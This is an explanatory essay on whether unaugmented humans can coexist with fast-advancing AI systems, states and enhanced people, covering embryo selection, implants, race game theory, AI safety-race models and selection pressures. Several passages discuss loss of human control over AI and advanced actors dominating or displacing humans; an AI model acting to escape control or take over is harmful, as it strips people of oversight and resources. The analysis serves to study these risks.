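# Coexistence between fast-advancing technological actors and unaugmented humans: races and negotiated restraint

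## The parties, the technologies and what coexistence would mean

Some states, companies, people and AI systems may advance much faster than humans who don't augment their bodies or brains. Bioethicists, arms race scholars and AI researchers have all asked whether the two groups could coexist for long, and on what terms.

Suppose ten thousand farmers in a valley refuse enhancing drugs, implants and genetic changes for themselves and their children, while the abilities of the actors around them double every three years. After three years these neighbours are twice as capable. The farmers can live with that, since people already deal with banks and armies far stronger than themselves. After thirty years, or ten doublings, the neighbours are about a thousand times as capable, though this figure is loose because ability has no agreed unit. The neighbours may still be friendly, but the farmers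 can no longer check what the neighbours tell them, could not resist them, and have little to sell that the neighbours could not make better.

In *The Case for Enhancing People* (The New Atlantis, 2011), Ronald Bailey cites the Amish as evidence that people can opt out in this way. They decide together which technologies to adopt, they accept modern medicine for the genetic diseases that affect them, and any member can leave. The example carries some weight, but the Amish live beside people with the same kind of brain, under laws that those people also need. Nobody has tried the arrangement with neighbours a thousand times as capable.

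An advanced actor is any party whose abilities grow much faster than those of unaugmented humans. It may be a state, a company, a group of enhanced people or an AI system. In practice these categories overlap, as when a company trains an AI system and a government buys its services. The risk of losing an election can restrain a government, the risk of losing investors can restrain a company, and ties to unaugmented relatives can restrain enhanced people. An AI system acting on its own has no such restraint unless its makers built in a substitute.

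Augmentation means raising a person's abilities beyond the ordinary human range by drugs, genetic change, implants or other technical means. Unaugmented humans are those who have not been augmented, whether by choice or for lack of access. Using a tool does not count as augmentation. *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025) gives the example of a calculator, which multiplies correctly without making its owner any better at arithmetic. The paper also uses a wider term, "intellectual augmentation", which includes the use of AI advisers. Under the narrower definition, a farmer who asks a chatbot about potato blight remains unaugmented, though she can use some of the abilities of technologically advanced neighbours without changing herself.

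### How far each route has got

Healthy people have long taken stimulants to stay awake or concentrate. Bailey expected drugs and other medical treatments of living adults to bring the fastest gains, but so far they have not. As of late 2026, no drug raises a healthy person's intelligence clearly beyond the ordinary human range.

Embryo selection is commercially available. During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a clinic makes several embryos, and a company adds up thousands of small genetic variants in each to estimate disease risks or traits. Orchid charges $2,500 an embryo, and Nucleus Genomics sells screening and IVF together for about $40,000, according to D'Agostino (2026) in *Optimized Offspring*. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Orchid scores only health risks, while Herasight also predicts height and IQ. The predictions are weak. Such scores explain 10% of variation on average,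 according to Porneso (2026) in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*, and *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult ‘polygenic g scores’* found 12% for general cognitive ability at age 25.

A score that explains 12% of the variance in ability has a correlation of about 0.35 with it. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, and siblings differ genetically by about 0.7 times as much as strangers do, so the predicted IQs of one couple's embryos have a standard deviation of roughly 15 × 0.35 × 0.7, or 3.7 points. By this rough calculation, the best of five embryos would beat the average one by about 4 points, and the best of ten by about 6. These gains are probably overestimates, because scores tend to predict differences between siblings less well than differences between strangers. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* gives 6 to 9 points for Herasight's predictor.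 Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* gives 14.3 points, but this is Nucleus's projected difference among ten embryos, presumably from lowest to highest, which is much larger than the gain over choosing at random. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded in December 2025 that clinics should not yet use the method.

Gene editing of human embryos partly works in the laboratory. A Columbia University group led by Dieter Egli edited two sites in human embryos using base editing, which nicks one strand of the DNA, whereas the older CRISPR method cuts both. Most of the edited embryos were mosaics, with different genomes in different cells, and development stopped when the team delivered the editor as RNA instead of protein, according to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*.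 *Nature* has since published the study. In IOCB Prague's *A study in Nature sheds new light on DNA repair* (2026), the study's first author warns that many safety questions must be answered before any clinical use. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) describes Origin Genomics, a New York company that hopes to answer them for disease genes.

Editing genes to enhance people is further off than repairing a single faulty gene. Porneso notes that one height-raising variant adds 0.1 to 1 millimetre per copy. Making someone five centimetres taller would therefore take at least twenty-five edits of the strongest kind, each made in both copies of the gene. Geneticists also do not know what most of these variants do.

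Brain implants remain experimental medical devices. In November 2026 Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, announced US permission to start its first pivotal trial, a late-stage trial whose results can support an application to sell the device. Silverman reported in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the company had worked with just over thirty participants. The studies in Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* cover device control, speech and, soon, vision, all for people with serious impairments. Erler and Müller point out that ordinary people cannot move a machine by thought, so these implants blur the border between cure and enhancement. But no implant yet makes a healthy user more intelligent than other people.

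AI systems have gone much further than any of these. They write much of the software at the companies that build them, work on long tasks with little help, and have settled open problems in mathematics. Brain emulations are still hypothetical. An emulation would be a program that copies a particular person's brain closely enough to think as that person does. *A path to human autonomy*, one author's essay on how humans might keep control of their future, forecasts a complete scan of a human brain, down to the synapses, by the mid-2030s and a running emulation perhaps a couple of years later.

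So the fast-advancing actors of late 2026 are AI systems and the companies and states that run them. Enhanced people hardly exist yet, and embryo selection adds a few points per generation at best. Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, turns the contrast into a small model. The unaided brain has a fixed capacity Φ_H. AI ability starts lower and grows exponentially:

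Φ_AI(t) = Φ_AI(0)·e^(kt)

AI ability equals human ability at time t₁ = (1/k)·ln(Φ_H / Φ_AI(0)). If AI starts at a quarter of human ability and doubles every three years, t₁ is six years away. After that, anyone who wants to keep up must augment themselves. In the model, implants only delay the point at which AI overtakes a person. Kitamura assumes that a person's real consent has to happen in the brain, and a brain can exchange no more information with a machine than it can itself process. AI therefore overtakes implant users at a later time, t₂. The next step is to add laboratory-grown brain tissue, with a growing risk that the user stops being the same person.

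The model contains no data and treats ability as a single number. Augmentation is "necessary" in it only because it assumes that people must compete with AI. Still, it illustrates that the line between the parties moves. If the curve stays exponential, everyone who stops at some level of augmentation ends up in the same position as the farmers.

### Unrestricted domains

An unrestricted domain is a place, field or activity in which no effective rule limits what anyone may build or do. A domain is still unrestricted if it has rules that nobody can enforce.

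Privately funded embryo editing in American laboratories comes close, as long as it stops short of pregnancy. For three decades Congress has barred federal money for research that creates or destroys human embryos, with narrow exceptions. Universities generally put such work through ethics review, as Columbia did, but the bioethicist Megan Allyse told Scientific American that no law requires it. The biologist Alexis Komor described a "gentleman's agreement" that had limited embryo editing in academic laboratories, and thought the Columbia group might have broken it. China had a rule backed by a penalty, and He Jiankui spent three years in prison, but only after he had announced the birth of two gene-edited girls in 2018.

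The search for better AI algorithms is another example. Training the largest models takes so much computing power that inspectors have some hope of detecting it. Algorithm research needs far less, and *A path to human autonomy* argues that a ban on it would have to cover every unmonitored personal computer in the world. Congress could regulate embryo laboratories next year, but a law against algorithm research would barely restrict it, so the two cases call for different remedies.

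### Three tests of coexistence

Coexistence is a lasting state in which unaugmented humans survive, keep enough resources to live as they choose, and are not compelled to augment. Each condition rules out an outcome that people might otherwise mistake for success.

Coexistence requires more than survival. If the neighbours moved the farmers to a reserve, fed them well and chose their work for them, the farmers would pass the first test but fail the second. How much is "enough" depends on how people live, and farmers need land and water as well as food. A group does not fail the test just because its share of the world's wealth is falling, though that decline may be the start of failure.

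Absorption is another outcome. Erler and Müller summarise Musk as reasoning that AI will make humans obsolete unless they radically augment themselves by merging with it. If everyone did so, there might be peace, but no unaugmented humans would be left to share it. If everyone merged freely, it would be hard to say who had been wronged. The third test is meant for people who would rather have refused.

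Coexistence does not require equal power, either. *A path to human autonomy* describes a future in which unenhanced humans live beside digital people and AIs, free to decline augmentation but with limited influence over the broad course of affairs. That arrangement can pass all three tests. But people without power seem to hold their land only as long as others allow it. This is why the definition includes the word "lasting", which rules out relying on a generous neighbour who may change his mind next year.

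Compulsion is the hardest of the tests to apply, because pressure comes in degrees. Soldiers may have to obey an order to use a device, and Erler and Müller also worry about pressure from employers. Bailey, who favours enhancement, concedes that a government might require everyone to use a very productive one. Competition can also put pressure on people without any formal requirement. In *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, Fechtel (2026) accuses screening companies of pressing parents to help their children compete from the first moments of life. Dolan (2026, *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly*) reports that 61% of people in one study were willing to screen embryos for non-medical traits. Ishii (2026, *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection*) expects use to spread because parents want those traits.

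One workable rule is that augmentation is forced if refusing it would make a person fail either of the first two tests. A farmer's daughter who cannot become a leading surgeon without an implant has lost something, but she can still live as her parents did. If nobody will hire her without one and there is no land left in the valley for her to farm, her choice is no longer free.

### Two relations, and two games

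Coexistence requires peace among the advanced actors and between them and unaugmented humans. The danger among advanced actors is a race, in which each advances faster or less safely than it would like because it fears falling behind. The remedy is restraint, which means forgoing or delaying an advance that an actor could make. But a bargain that ends the race may do nothing for unaugmented humans, or may harm them.

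Suppose two powers contest 100 units of energy, of which unaugmented communities now use 40. Fighting would leave each power with 20 units. Each would get 30 by dividing only the energy that nobody else uses, or 50 by dividing all of it. Both deals beat fighting, but the powers prefer the second, which ruins the unaugmented communities by taking all the energy they use. The powers can ignore these communities' objections because the communities cannot wreck the bargain. European governments behaved in much this way at the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, where they agreed on rules for claiming African coasts without any African ruler taking part. The danger is smaller while governments still answer to unaugmented voters, because they then bring those voters' interests into the negotiation.

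Game theory has two standard models for the first relation. In each, actors A and B choose separately whether to restrain themselves or advance. The first number in a cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. This is a prisoner's dilemma:

| | B restrains | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A advances | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by advancing whatever B does. If B shows restraint, A gets 5 instead of 3, and if B advances, A gets 1 instead of 0. The same is true for B, so both advance and get 1 each, although both would have preferred the 3 each from mutual restraint. Trust does not help in a single round, because an actor gains most from advancing when it is certain the other will show restraint.

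The stag hunt takes its name from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer only if all of them hold their posts, while any one of them can desert to catch a hare:

| | B restrains | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A advances | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Here A does best by copying B, so mutual restraint is stable once it exists, and so is a race. If p is the probability that A assigns to B's restraint, A's average payoff is 4p from restraint and 3p + 2(1 − p) from advancing, so A restrains itself only if p is above two thirds. Two actors who both prefer mutual restraint, with its payoff of 4, can still race because each doubts the other will show restraint. The security dilemma, in which one side's precautions alarm the other, increases that doubt.

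In a stag hunt, inspections and open talk may be enough to secure restraint, since each side only needs to know that the other is restraining itself. In a prisoner's dilemma, somebody has to change the payoffs. A penalty of 2.5 on an actor who advances while the other restrains itself would cut that actor's payoff from 5 in the first table to 2.5, below the 3 for mutual restraint, and turn the game into a stag hunt.

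Which table fits depends on what a lone winner gets. If the leader can safely take nearly everything, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If a hurried advance is likely to end in a disaster that also strikes the winner, the winner's payoff of 5 shrinks and a stag hunt is the better model. *A path to human autonomy* leans towards the prisoner's dilemma, suggesting that power-sharing among nations is probably infeasible because a defector could gain power so quickly. The essay also includes a reply from Naci Cankaya, co-author of a piece on sharing AI's power and benefits internationally, who said that one can see the situation itself as the problem, rather than the other prisoner. In terms of the tables, Cankaya suggests trying to change the payoffs.

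## How a technology race starts and what it does to safety

Two parties who would both rather go slowly can still end up racing. In 1950 the political scientist John Herz named one way this happens the "security dilemma". A state unsure of its neighbours' intentions builds up its army for protection. The neighbours are unsure of its intentions too, so they build up theirs, and the first state ends up less safe than before. Robert Jervis, who developed the idea in a 1978 article, argued that its severity depends mainly on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether outsiders can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. For example, a fortress doesn't threaten neighbouring states, but a tank division could be there to defend a border or to invade across it.

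Fear of a rival may drive a race even when the rival is far from succeeding. Fear of a German bomb helped drive the American one, as Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) recount in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, but Germany never came close to building one. Einstein later wrote that he would have done nothing for the American project had he known the Germans would fail. During the project, the physicist Edward Teller worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and he privately urged the government to delay for more calculations and tests. The team showed that ignition was improbable, but the worry lasted until after the first test in 1945.

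### Human enhancement as an arms race

*The Transhuman Security Dilemma* (McIntosh, 2010) applies Herz's idea to human enhancement, starting with the motives for it. Armies want soldiers who need less food and sleep, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had a programme aimed at keeping a soldier's mind working for at least 96 hours without sleep. Companies sell whatever people will buy, and any that refused to sell enhancements would lose business to those that sold them. Individuals like feeling better, and parents want an advantage for their children.

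These motives would exist even without rivalry. The security dilemma adds a reason to act on them early, because a group that cannot tell whether others are holding back has to plan as if they are not. McIntosh considers whether people might use the technology to make themselves gentler, but answers that those who stayed aggressive would then rule the rest.

He thinks inspectors would struggle to verify a worldwide ban and that countries disagree about what to ban. Some countries would attract business with looser rules, as tax havens do. He concludes that attempts at regulation are "virtually certain" to fail.

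That conclusion is stronger than his premises. McIntosh mostly shows that some people get round regulation, not that regulation makes no difference. He draws a comparison with weapons of mass destruction, whose spread he says governments could at best manage and endure, but he also credits the superpowers with slowing the spread of nuclear technology. Nine states have nuclear weapons some eighty years after the first test, far fewer than could have built them. If rules on enhancement limited its spread that much, most unaugmented people would have reason to welcome them, even if some people evaded them.

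The paper's appendix lists median forecasts from three American conferences on converging technologies, which allow a rough check on the pace. Participants expected altered biochemistry to give soldiers greater endurance by 2015, uncrewed combat vehicles by 2020, and a more durable and energetic human body by 2025. Only the uncrewed vehicles have arrived, unless one counts the stimulants that air forces were already giving to pilots. States competed hard over machines that gave them an advantage, but much less over changes to soldiers, which have not yet given them one. Because there has been so little useful enhancement for militaries to demand, the years since 2010 are a poor test of whether a ban on it could survive military demand.

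Armies are keeping open the option of enhancing their soldiers. In 2024 NATO adopted a strategy on biotechnology and human enhancement that combines principles for responsible use with plans to guard against misuse by rivals. In 2020 a French military ethics committee approved research on augmenting soldiers, but opposed changes that would impair their free will or their return to civilian life. The same year John Ratcliffe, then the US director of national intelligence, wrote that China had run tests on its own soldiers in the hope of enhancing them biologically, but he published no evidence. Such an accusation can start a security dilemma even if it is false. The French limits are a small piece of evidence that a country can restrain itself even while worrying about what its rivals will do.

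Jervis's two conditions suggest which enhancements to worry about. Nearly all of them are hard to classify as defensive or offensive, because a drug that keeps a sentry awake also keeps a raider awake. But they differ greatly in how quickly they could shift the balance. A drug could reach a whole army in months. Embryo selection, whose gains are small so far, would take about twenty years to produce soldiers, and a rival would have most of that time to respond. Embryo selection is also harder to detect. A blood test can find many drugs, but a selected embryo is one the parents might have had anyway and carries no mark of the selection. McIntosh's doubts about verification therefore apply most strongly to embryo selection, which militaries have the least reason to rush.

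### The rat race between cohorts

Enhanced people could also race one another outside the military. Sparrow (2015), in *Enhancement and Obsolescence*, asks what would happen if enhancements improved as fast as phones and cameras. An enhancement would look clumsy after five years and be badly out of date after ten. People would be at their peak, relative to others, for two or three years in their early twenties, compared with perhaps twenty or thirty years today. They would then fall further behind with each new cohort. Sparrow calls this an "enhanced rat race" and argues that it could be rational to prefer a ban on some enhancements, even ones that benefit their users.

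The argument applies only to enhancements that people can't update. The owner of an exoskeleton can buy a new one, but parents get one chance to select or edit an embryo, and some brain implants may work only if surgeons fit them in early childhood, while the brain can still learn to use them. In adults, scar tissue from earlier surgery may rule out the next device. Public funding wouldn't solve this because, as Sparrow points out, the state would have to re-enhance the entire population every few years, assuming that was medically possible at all.

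One reply to Sparrow is that embryo enhancement would advance more slowly than he assumes. He concedes that his worry fades if big improvements take decades, because each generation already gives way to the next. Nobody can be sure that an edited embryo will become an unusually able adult until it has grown up, so a developer who wanted proof would wait about twenty years between versions, compared with one year for phone makers. Embryo selection could improve faster, because geneticists can refine their predictions with data from living adults, but it is limited to the embryos a couple can produce. Another reply is that some benefits last even when later generations get better enhancements. A woman whose parents chose her embryo for a low risk of heart disease keeps that benefit whatever the next cohort gets. Sparrow's case is strongest for competitive advantages, such as those that help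 someone win a place at a selective university.

If he is right about those, a thirty-year-old with outdated enhancements would have the same reason as an unaugmented neighbour to vote for a limit on the next round.

### What racing does to safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

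A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If a rival builds a working AI, a team gets 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad to it as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by d (the paper writes Δ). If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake only by dropping its own safety below s − d. Its choice comes down to two payoffs:

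- by staying behind, it gets s(1 − e), because the leader's AI works with probability s;
- by overtaking, it gets just under s − d, because its own AI now works with that probability.

The laggard benefits from overtaking if s − d > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > d/e. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of d/e, the highest that does not tempt the laggard to overtake, or 1 if d/e is greater than 1.

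With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 60%. If enmity falls to 0.25, safety rises to 0.8 and the risk falls to 20%. The leader in the first case keeps its safety low to stay ahead, not because it is reckless. If it raised its safety to 0.9, the laggard could overtake it with safety just under 0.7, for a higher payoff than the 0.45 from staying behind. If the two teams are exactly level, both drop all precautions and disaster is certain, however mild their enmity. This result is hard to believe, and it comes from the assumption that even the smallest lead decides the race.

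Armstrong and colleagues then varied the number of teams and what they know. The table shows the results of their formulas for capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
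| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowing rivals' capabilities generally makes a race more dangerous. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks only if it is weak, so a reckless winner requires every team to be weak. When teams also know their rivals' capabilities, strong teams cut precautions too if a rival is close behind. But this knowledge can make a race safer when enmity is low and teams' capabilities differ little. More teams usually increase the danger as well, except when teams know only their own capabilities and those capabilities vary widely, because extra competitors then make a weak winner less likely. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2026) supports the general link between more competitors and more danger with a newer model, in which splitting an industry's fixed resources among more firms shifts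 those resources towards speed.

### What later models change

Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to the 2013 model. The team with the higher score is more likely to win but not certain to, and a number m, called "decisiveness", sets how much more likely. With a lead of 0.2 in the final scores, the leader wins 55% of the time at m = 1 and 77% at m = 6. As m grows without limit, the leader's chance of winning approaches 100%, and the model reduces to the 2013 one.

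Luck reverses part of the finding about information. If a small lead barely improves the odds, teams have less reason to give up safety for it, and teams that learn they are far apart compete less. In the case the paper plots, with enmity at 0.9, openness is more dangerous than private information only when m is above about 6. So inspectors who reveal each side's progress could ease or intensify a race, depending on how close the sides are and how much a small lead improves the odds.

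The paper uses the missile race of the 1950s as one of its illustrations. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, apparently hoping that the United States would give up. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the Americans built faster. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, so the Americans had been racing against a lead that did not exist. The danger in that race was war, whereas the model is about a technology that goes wrong when somebody first uses it.

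A bigger lead is not always safer, either. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states deciding whether to deploy a technology before they have learned to reduce its risks. A laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, holds off deploying unless it catches up. A capable and very hostile laggard may cut corners to catch up, so closing the gap can reduce the danger to everyone, whereas in the 2013 model a wider gap could only improve safety.

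*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that even the risk of an extreme disaster would not frighten everyone into stopping. In a simplified version of the argument, an AI works with probability 0.7, whoever deploys it, and otherwise causes a disaster in which every player loses D. Deploying first is worth 10 if the AI works, and coming second is worth 2. The first player expects 0.7 × 10 − 0.3D, and the second expects 0.7 × 2 − 0.3D. The disaster term is the same for both, so going first is better by 5.6 however large D is.

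The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the rival will deploy anyway and that waiting does not reduce the risk. If both players could wait until the risk fell from 0.3 to 0.1, each would reduce its expected loss by 0.2D, so a larger D would be a stronger reason to wait.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms whose technology advances faster than safety research. The danger grows with the gap between capability and safety. When the firms are level, they both pause if the gap is still small and race if it is large. This makes some sense, since safety research takes longer to close a larger gap. Faster safety research, a more dangerous technology and more patient firms all favour pausing. But even when safety research moves almost as fast as the firms can, racing remains a possible equilibrium. If an agreement is postponed until the danger is obvious, the gap may by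 then be too wide for a pause to hold.

All of this is theory, but in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a simple race game and analysed the choices of 338 of them. In each round, a player moved forward 1 step by choosing "Safe" or 1.5 steps by choosing "Unsafe". Choosing "Unsafe" also paid more immediately, but it raised the chance of a setback at the end, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

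Players were no more careful at 90% than at 60%, although the researchers had predicted they would be. A player's general taste for risk didn't predict unsafe choices either. In an analysis the researchers had not planned beforehand, an unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds that a player would make an unsafe move in the next round by a factor of about 1.8 to 1.9. There was weaker evidence for the effect in the paper's title, that being behind makes unsafe choices more likely. That result was only just statistically significant in one version of the analysis and fell short in another. The setback also hit only the player who had taken the risks, so the experiment can't show how people behave when a disaster would strike both sides. The results fit the stag hunt better than the prisoner's dilemma, in that players tended to copy their opponent's moves.

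### Is the competition over AI a race?

Many American politicians and executives talk as if the United States and China were already racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the best humans at every kind of mental work. In 2024 a US congressional commission on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to get there first. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that China is taking part. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the rhetoric of the AI race, as finding that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of those actors, such as technology companies, benefit if the US government believes it.

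Part of the evidence against a government race is the absence of secrecy like that of the nuclear arms race. The United States has also allowed some sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China, which would be surprising if the two countries were in an all-out race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that researchers still move between leading laboratories and countries, and that developers release many advanced models for anyone to download. These are fair points, but a secret programme would leave little public trace, and Rendall and colleagues limit their claims about China to its public conduct.

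Companies may be racing even if Beijing is not. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. His call is at least some evidence that Anthropic is moving faster than he would like, which is a sign of a race. Alternatively, a leading company may want to freeze the competition while it is ahead.

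Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the case for racing to build AGI before arguing against it. The case assumes that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it first could dominate everyone else, that national security depends on who controls it first, and that somebody else is racing or soon will be. Supporters add that aligned AI, meaning AI that acts as its makers intend, would bring cures and growth sooner. They also argue that safety researchers need advanced systems to study and to work with, so a slowdown would delay safety research.

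The best argument for keeping a lead is that the leader can use some of its spare time to get safety right. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver" and that the leader could then oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength. The formula from *Racing to the Precipice* partly supports him. If enmity is 0.5, doubling the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 doubles the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.8. But if the effort to pull ahead also raises enmity from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety stays at 0.4 despite the larger lead.

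However, Rendall and colleagues describe three dangers for a country that races. First, it may lose. Second, it may bring on a war, because AI could speed up military decisions, including nuclear ones, and leave each side unsure how strong the other is. A state that expects a rival to gain a decisive advantage may also consider attacking first. Third, everyone may lose control of the AI, in which case it matters little who built it. Only this last danger is new, and it weakens the case for racing most because it lowers the value of winning.

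Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar view by adjusting a payoff table one step at a time. The numbers are one side's payoffs, and only their order matters.

| Step in the argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Add the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Doubt that the winner can dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
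| Add the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma. The second row is still one, so making the race more dangerous isn't enough to stop it. By the last row, the game is a stag hunt.

The payoff for racing alone drops from 4 to 3 because there are reasons to doubt that the first country to reach AGI could dominate the rest. It might need to be many steps ahead, and rivals could steal its models or sabotage its data centres. A very fast burst of AI progress might create a large enough lead, but it would also make the leader more likely to lose control. These reasons are good but not decisive. Someone confident that the winner will dominate could put the payoff for racing alone at 6, above the 5 for mutual restraint, and the prisoner's dilemma would return. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its opponent is certain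 to race. They reply that no opponent is certain to race, and that by racing, a country makes the other more likely to do so.

They also dispute the claim that safety research needs fast progress. If AI advances twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study systems at each level before more capable ones replace them. Many safety methods test a system for danger, and a warning is of little use to a developer under too much competitive pressure to stop. Aligned AI would not be enough on its own either, because it would not stop a government from misusing its power, or people from gradually handing control to machines to keep up with competitors who were doing so.

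Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner's plan depends on China standing by while the United States builds superintelligence, and then either accepting American terms or being defeated with bearable losses. An American monopoly could also help a would-be dictator at home. The plan also assumes that the leader would use its lead to improve safety. In September 2026, President Trump played down calls from Amodei and others for a slowdown and insisted that the United States was ahead of China.

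## How unaugmented humans could lose ground without being attacked

Ending the race would not be enough to protect unaugmented humans. Even if every government and company developing AI trusted the others and advanced only as fast as it wanted to, some ways of living and working would still earn more, grow faster or support more people than others. Over the decades, those ways would take up more of the world's land and wealth. This process, called selection, works without fear or hostility, so the inspections and open talks that can settle a stag hunt do nothing to stop it.

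Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition pushes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The standard is what the dominant actors would have picked beforehand if they could have chosen together. A compromise that fully satisfies nobody still counts as chosen, and so does a market or an election that people set up on purpose.

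An evolutionary future can therefore occur without a failure of coexistence, and vice versa. If two powers agree to divide all the world's energy and leave none for the farmers in the valley, they ruin the farmers by choice. Uncontrolled competition might leave the farmers comfortable without anyone having arranged it.

### How farming displaced foraging

Assadi's main historical case is the spread of agriculture. Farming feeds more people per acre than hunting and gathering, so farming populations grew and needed more land. Farmers tended to win when they fought foragers for it. Foragers could move away, die or take up farming, and after thousands of years nearly everyone farmed.

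When farmers displaced foragers, the farmers were the technologically advanced actors. Suppose a valley can feed 50 foragers or 1,000 farmers, and a population of 1,000 farmers grows by 1% a year. After 70 years there are about 2,000 farmers, and half of them need another valley. They outnumber the 50 foragers living there by twenty to one, and could take the land without disliking the foragers.

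Farming does not seem to have made early farmers healthier. Assadi reports that they were more malnourished and diseased than foragers, citing a 1995 review by Clark Spencer Larsen and a 2009 paper by Patricia Lambert. Skeletons from many early farming sites have more decayed teeth and more signs of anaemia and infection. But this evidence is hard to interpret, as the anthropologist James Wood and colleagues pointed out in 1992. Bone takes time to react to disease, so a marked skeleton may belong to somebody who survived an illness that killed others before it could leave a trace. Health also varied with the region and the crop. These doubts need not undermine Assadi's argument, which depends only on farming having spread for some reason other than offering a better life.

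Ancient DNA mostly supports the view that farmers replaced foragers in Europe, rather than foragers copying their farming neighbours, since the first European farmers descended largely from Anatolian migrants. The case is an imperfect model for peaceful loss because some of the replacement was violent. It shows that a way of life can disappear without anyone deciding that it should, but it doesn't show that the people who live that way will be unharmed.

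### Minds under selection

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) considered how selection might affect minds that can copy and edit themselves. One of his two scenarios starts with brain emulations, some of which make many copies of themselves. Engineers then learn to isolate individual mental abilities and connect them to other minds. An emulation with accounts to do rents an arithmetic module instead of keeping its own. Later it rents a language module, and eventually an executive module that makes its personal decisions. Each step saves money. Emulations that keep doing their own thinking are less efficient and gradually lose out to competitors that don't.

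The economy at the end of this process could be rich and complex but contain no conscious beings. Bostrom does not object to machines replacing biological humans, provided the machines have experiences and a welfare of their own. He also allows that the scenario may be wrong on technical grounds. Whole minds might remain the most efficient arrangement if arithmetic, language and decision-making work well only when they have developed together, but nobody knows whether they would.

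In Bostrom's other scenario, the workers stay conscious but stop enjoying anything. Jokes, friendship, sport and music take time away from production, and the most successful minds work without pause to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". One objection is that people danced and joked throughout their evolutionary past, when competition was fierce. Biologists often explain such displays as signals of health or wit that are hard to fake and help to attract mates and allies. Bostrom answers that a mind that copies itself needs no mate, and that an auditor could check its qualities more efficiently, just as lenders already prefer bank statements to expensive watches as evidence of wealth.

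Both scenarios depend on fast copying. Incomes have risen for two centuries partly because people have fewer children than they could support, and because children take a long time to grow up. A population of emulations might double in days. Unless something limited the copying, wages would fall to roughly the cost of running one more copy.

Selection favours whatever spreads, which may not be the most capable group. Bostrom mentions the Hutterites, a religious community whose women had nine children on average. The Amish have grown from about 5,000 people in 1900 to about 400,000, doubling roughly every twenty years, while adopting technology more slowly than their neighbours. These cases are a good reason to distrust any simple rule that less technological groups must shrink, though they are less reassuring when the competitors are software.

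Bostrom's scenarios endanger the farmers partly indirectly, because selection purely for output would remove neighbours who enjoy company or old customs. Such neighbours might go on buying the farmers' cheese and respecting their fences even when doing so is no longer profitable.

### A falling share of a growing total

Bostrom distinguishes two senses in which one group can outcompete another. It can take over the other group's resources until that group dies out, or it can grow so much faster that the other group's share of the total keeps shrinking, even though that group survives, perhaps in undiminished numbers.

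A falling share can be quite compatible with getting richer. Suppose unaugmented humans own 90 units of wealth, growing at 3% a year, and advanced actors own 10 units, growing at 30%. After t years the human share is

90 × 1.03^t / (90 × 1.03^t + 10 × 1.30^t)

| Year | Human wealth | Advanced actors' wealth | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 10 | 121 | 138 | 47% |
| 20 | 163 | 1,900 | 8% |
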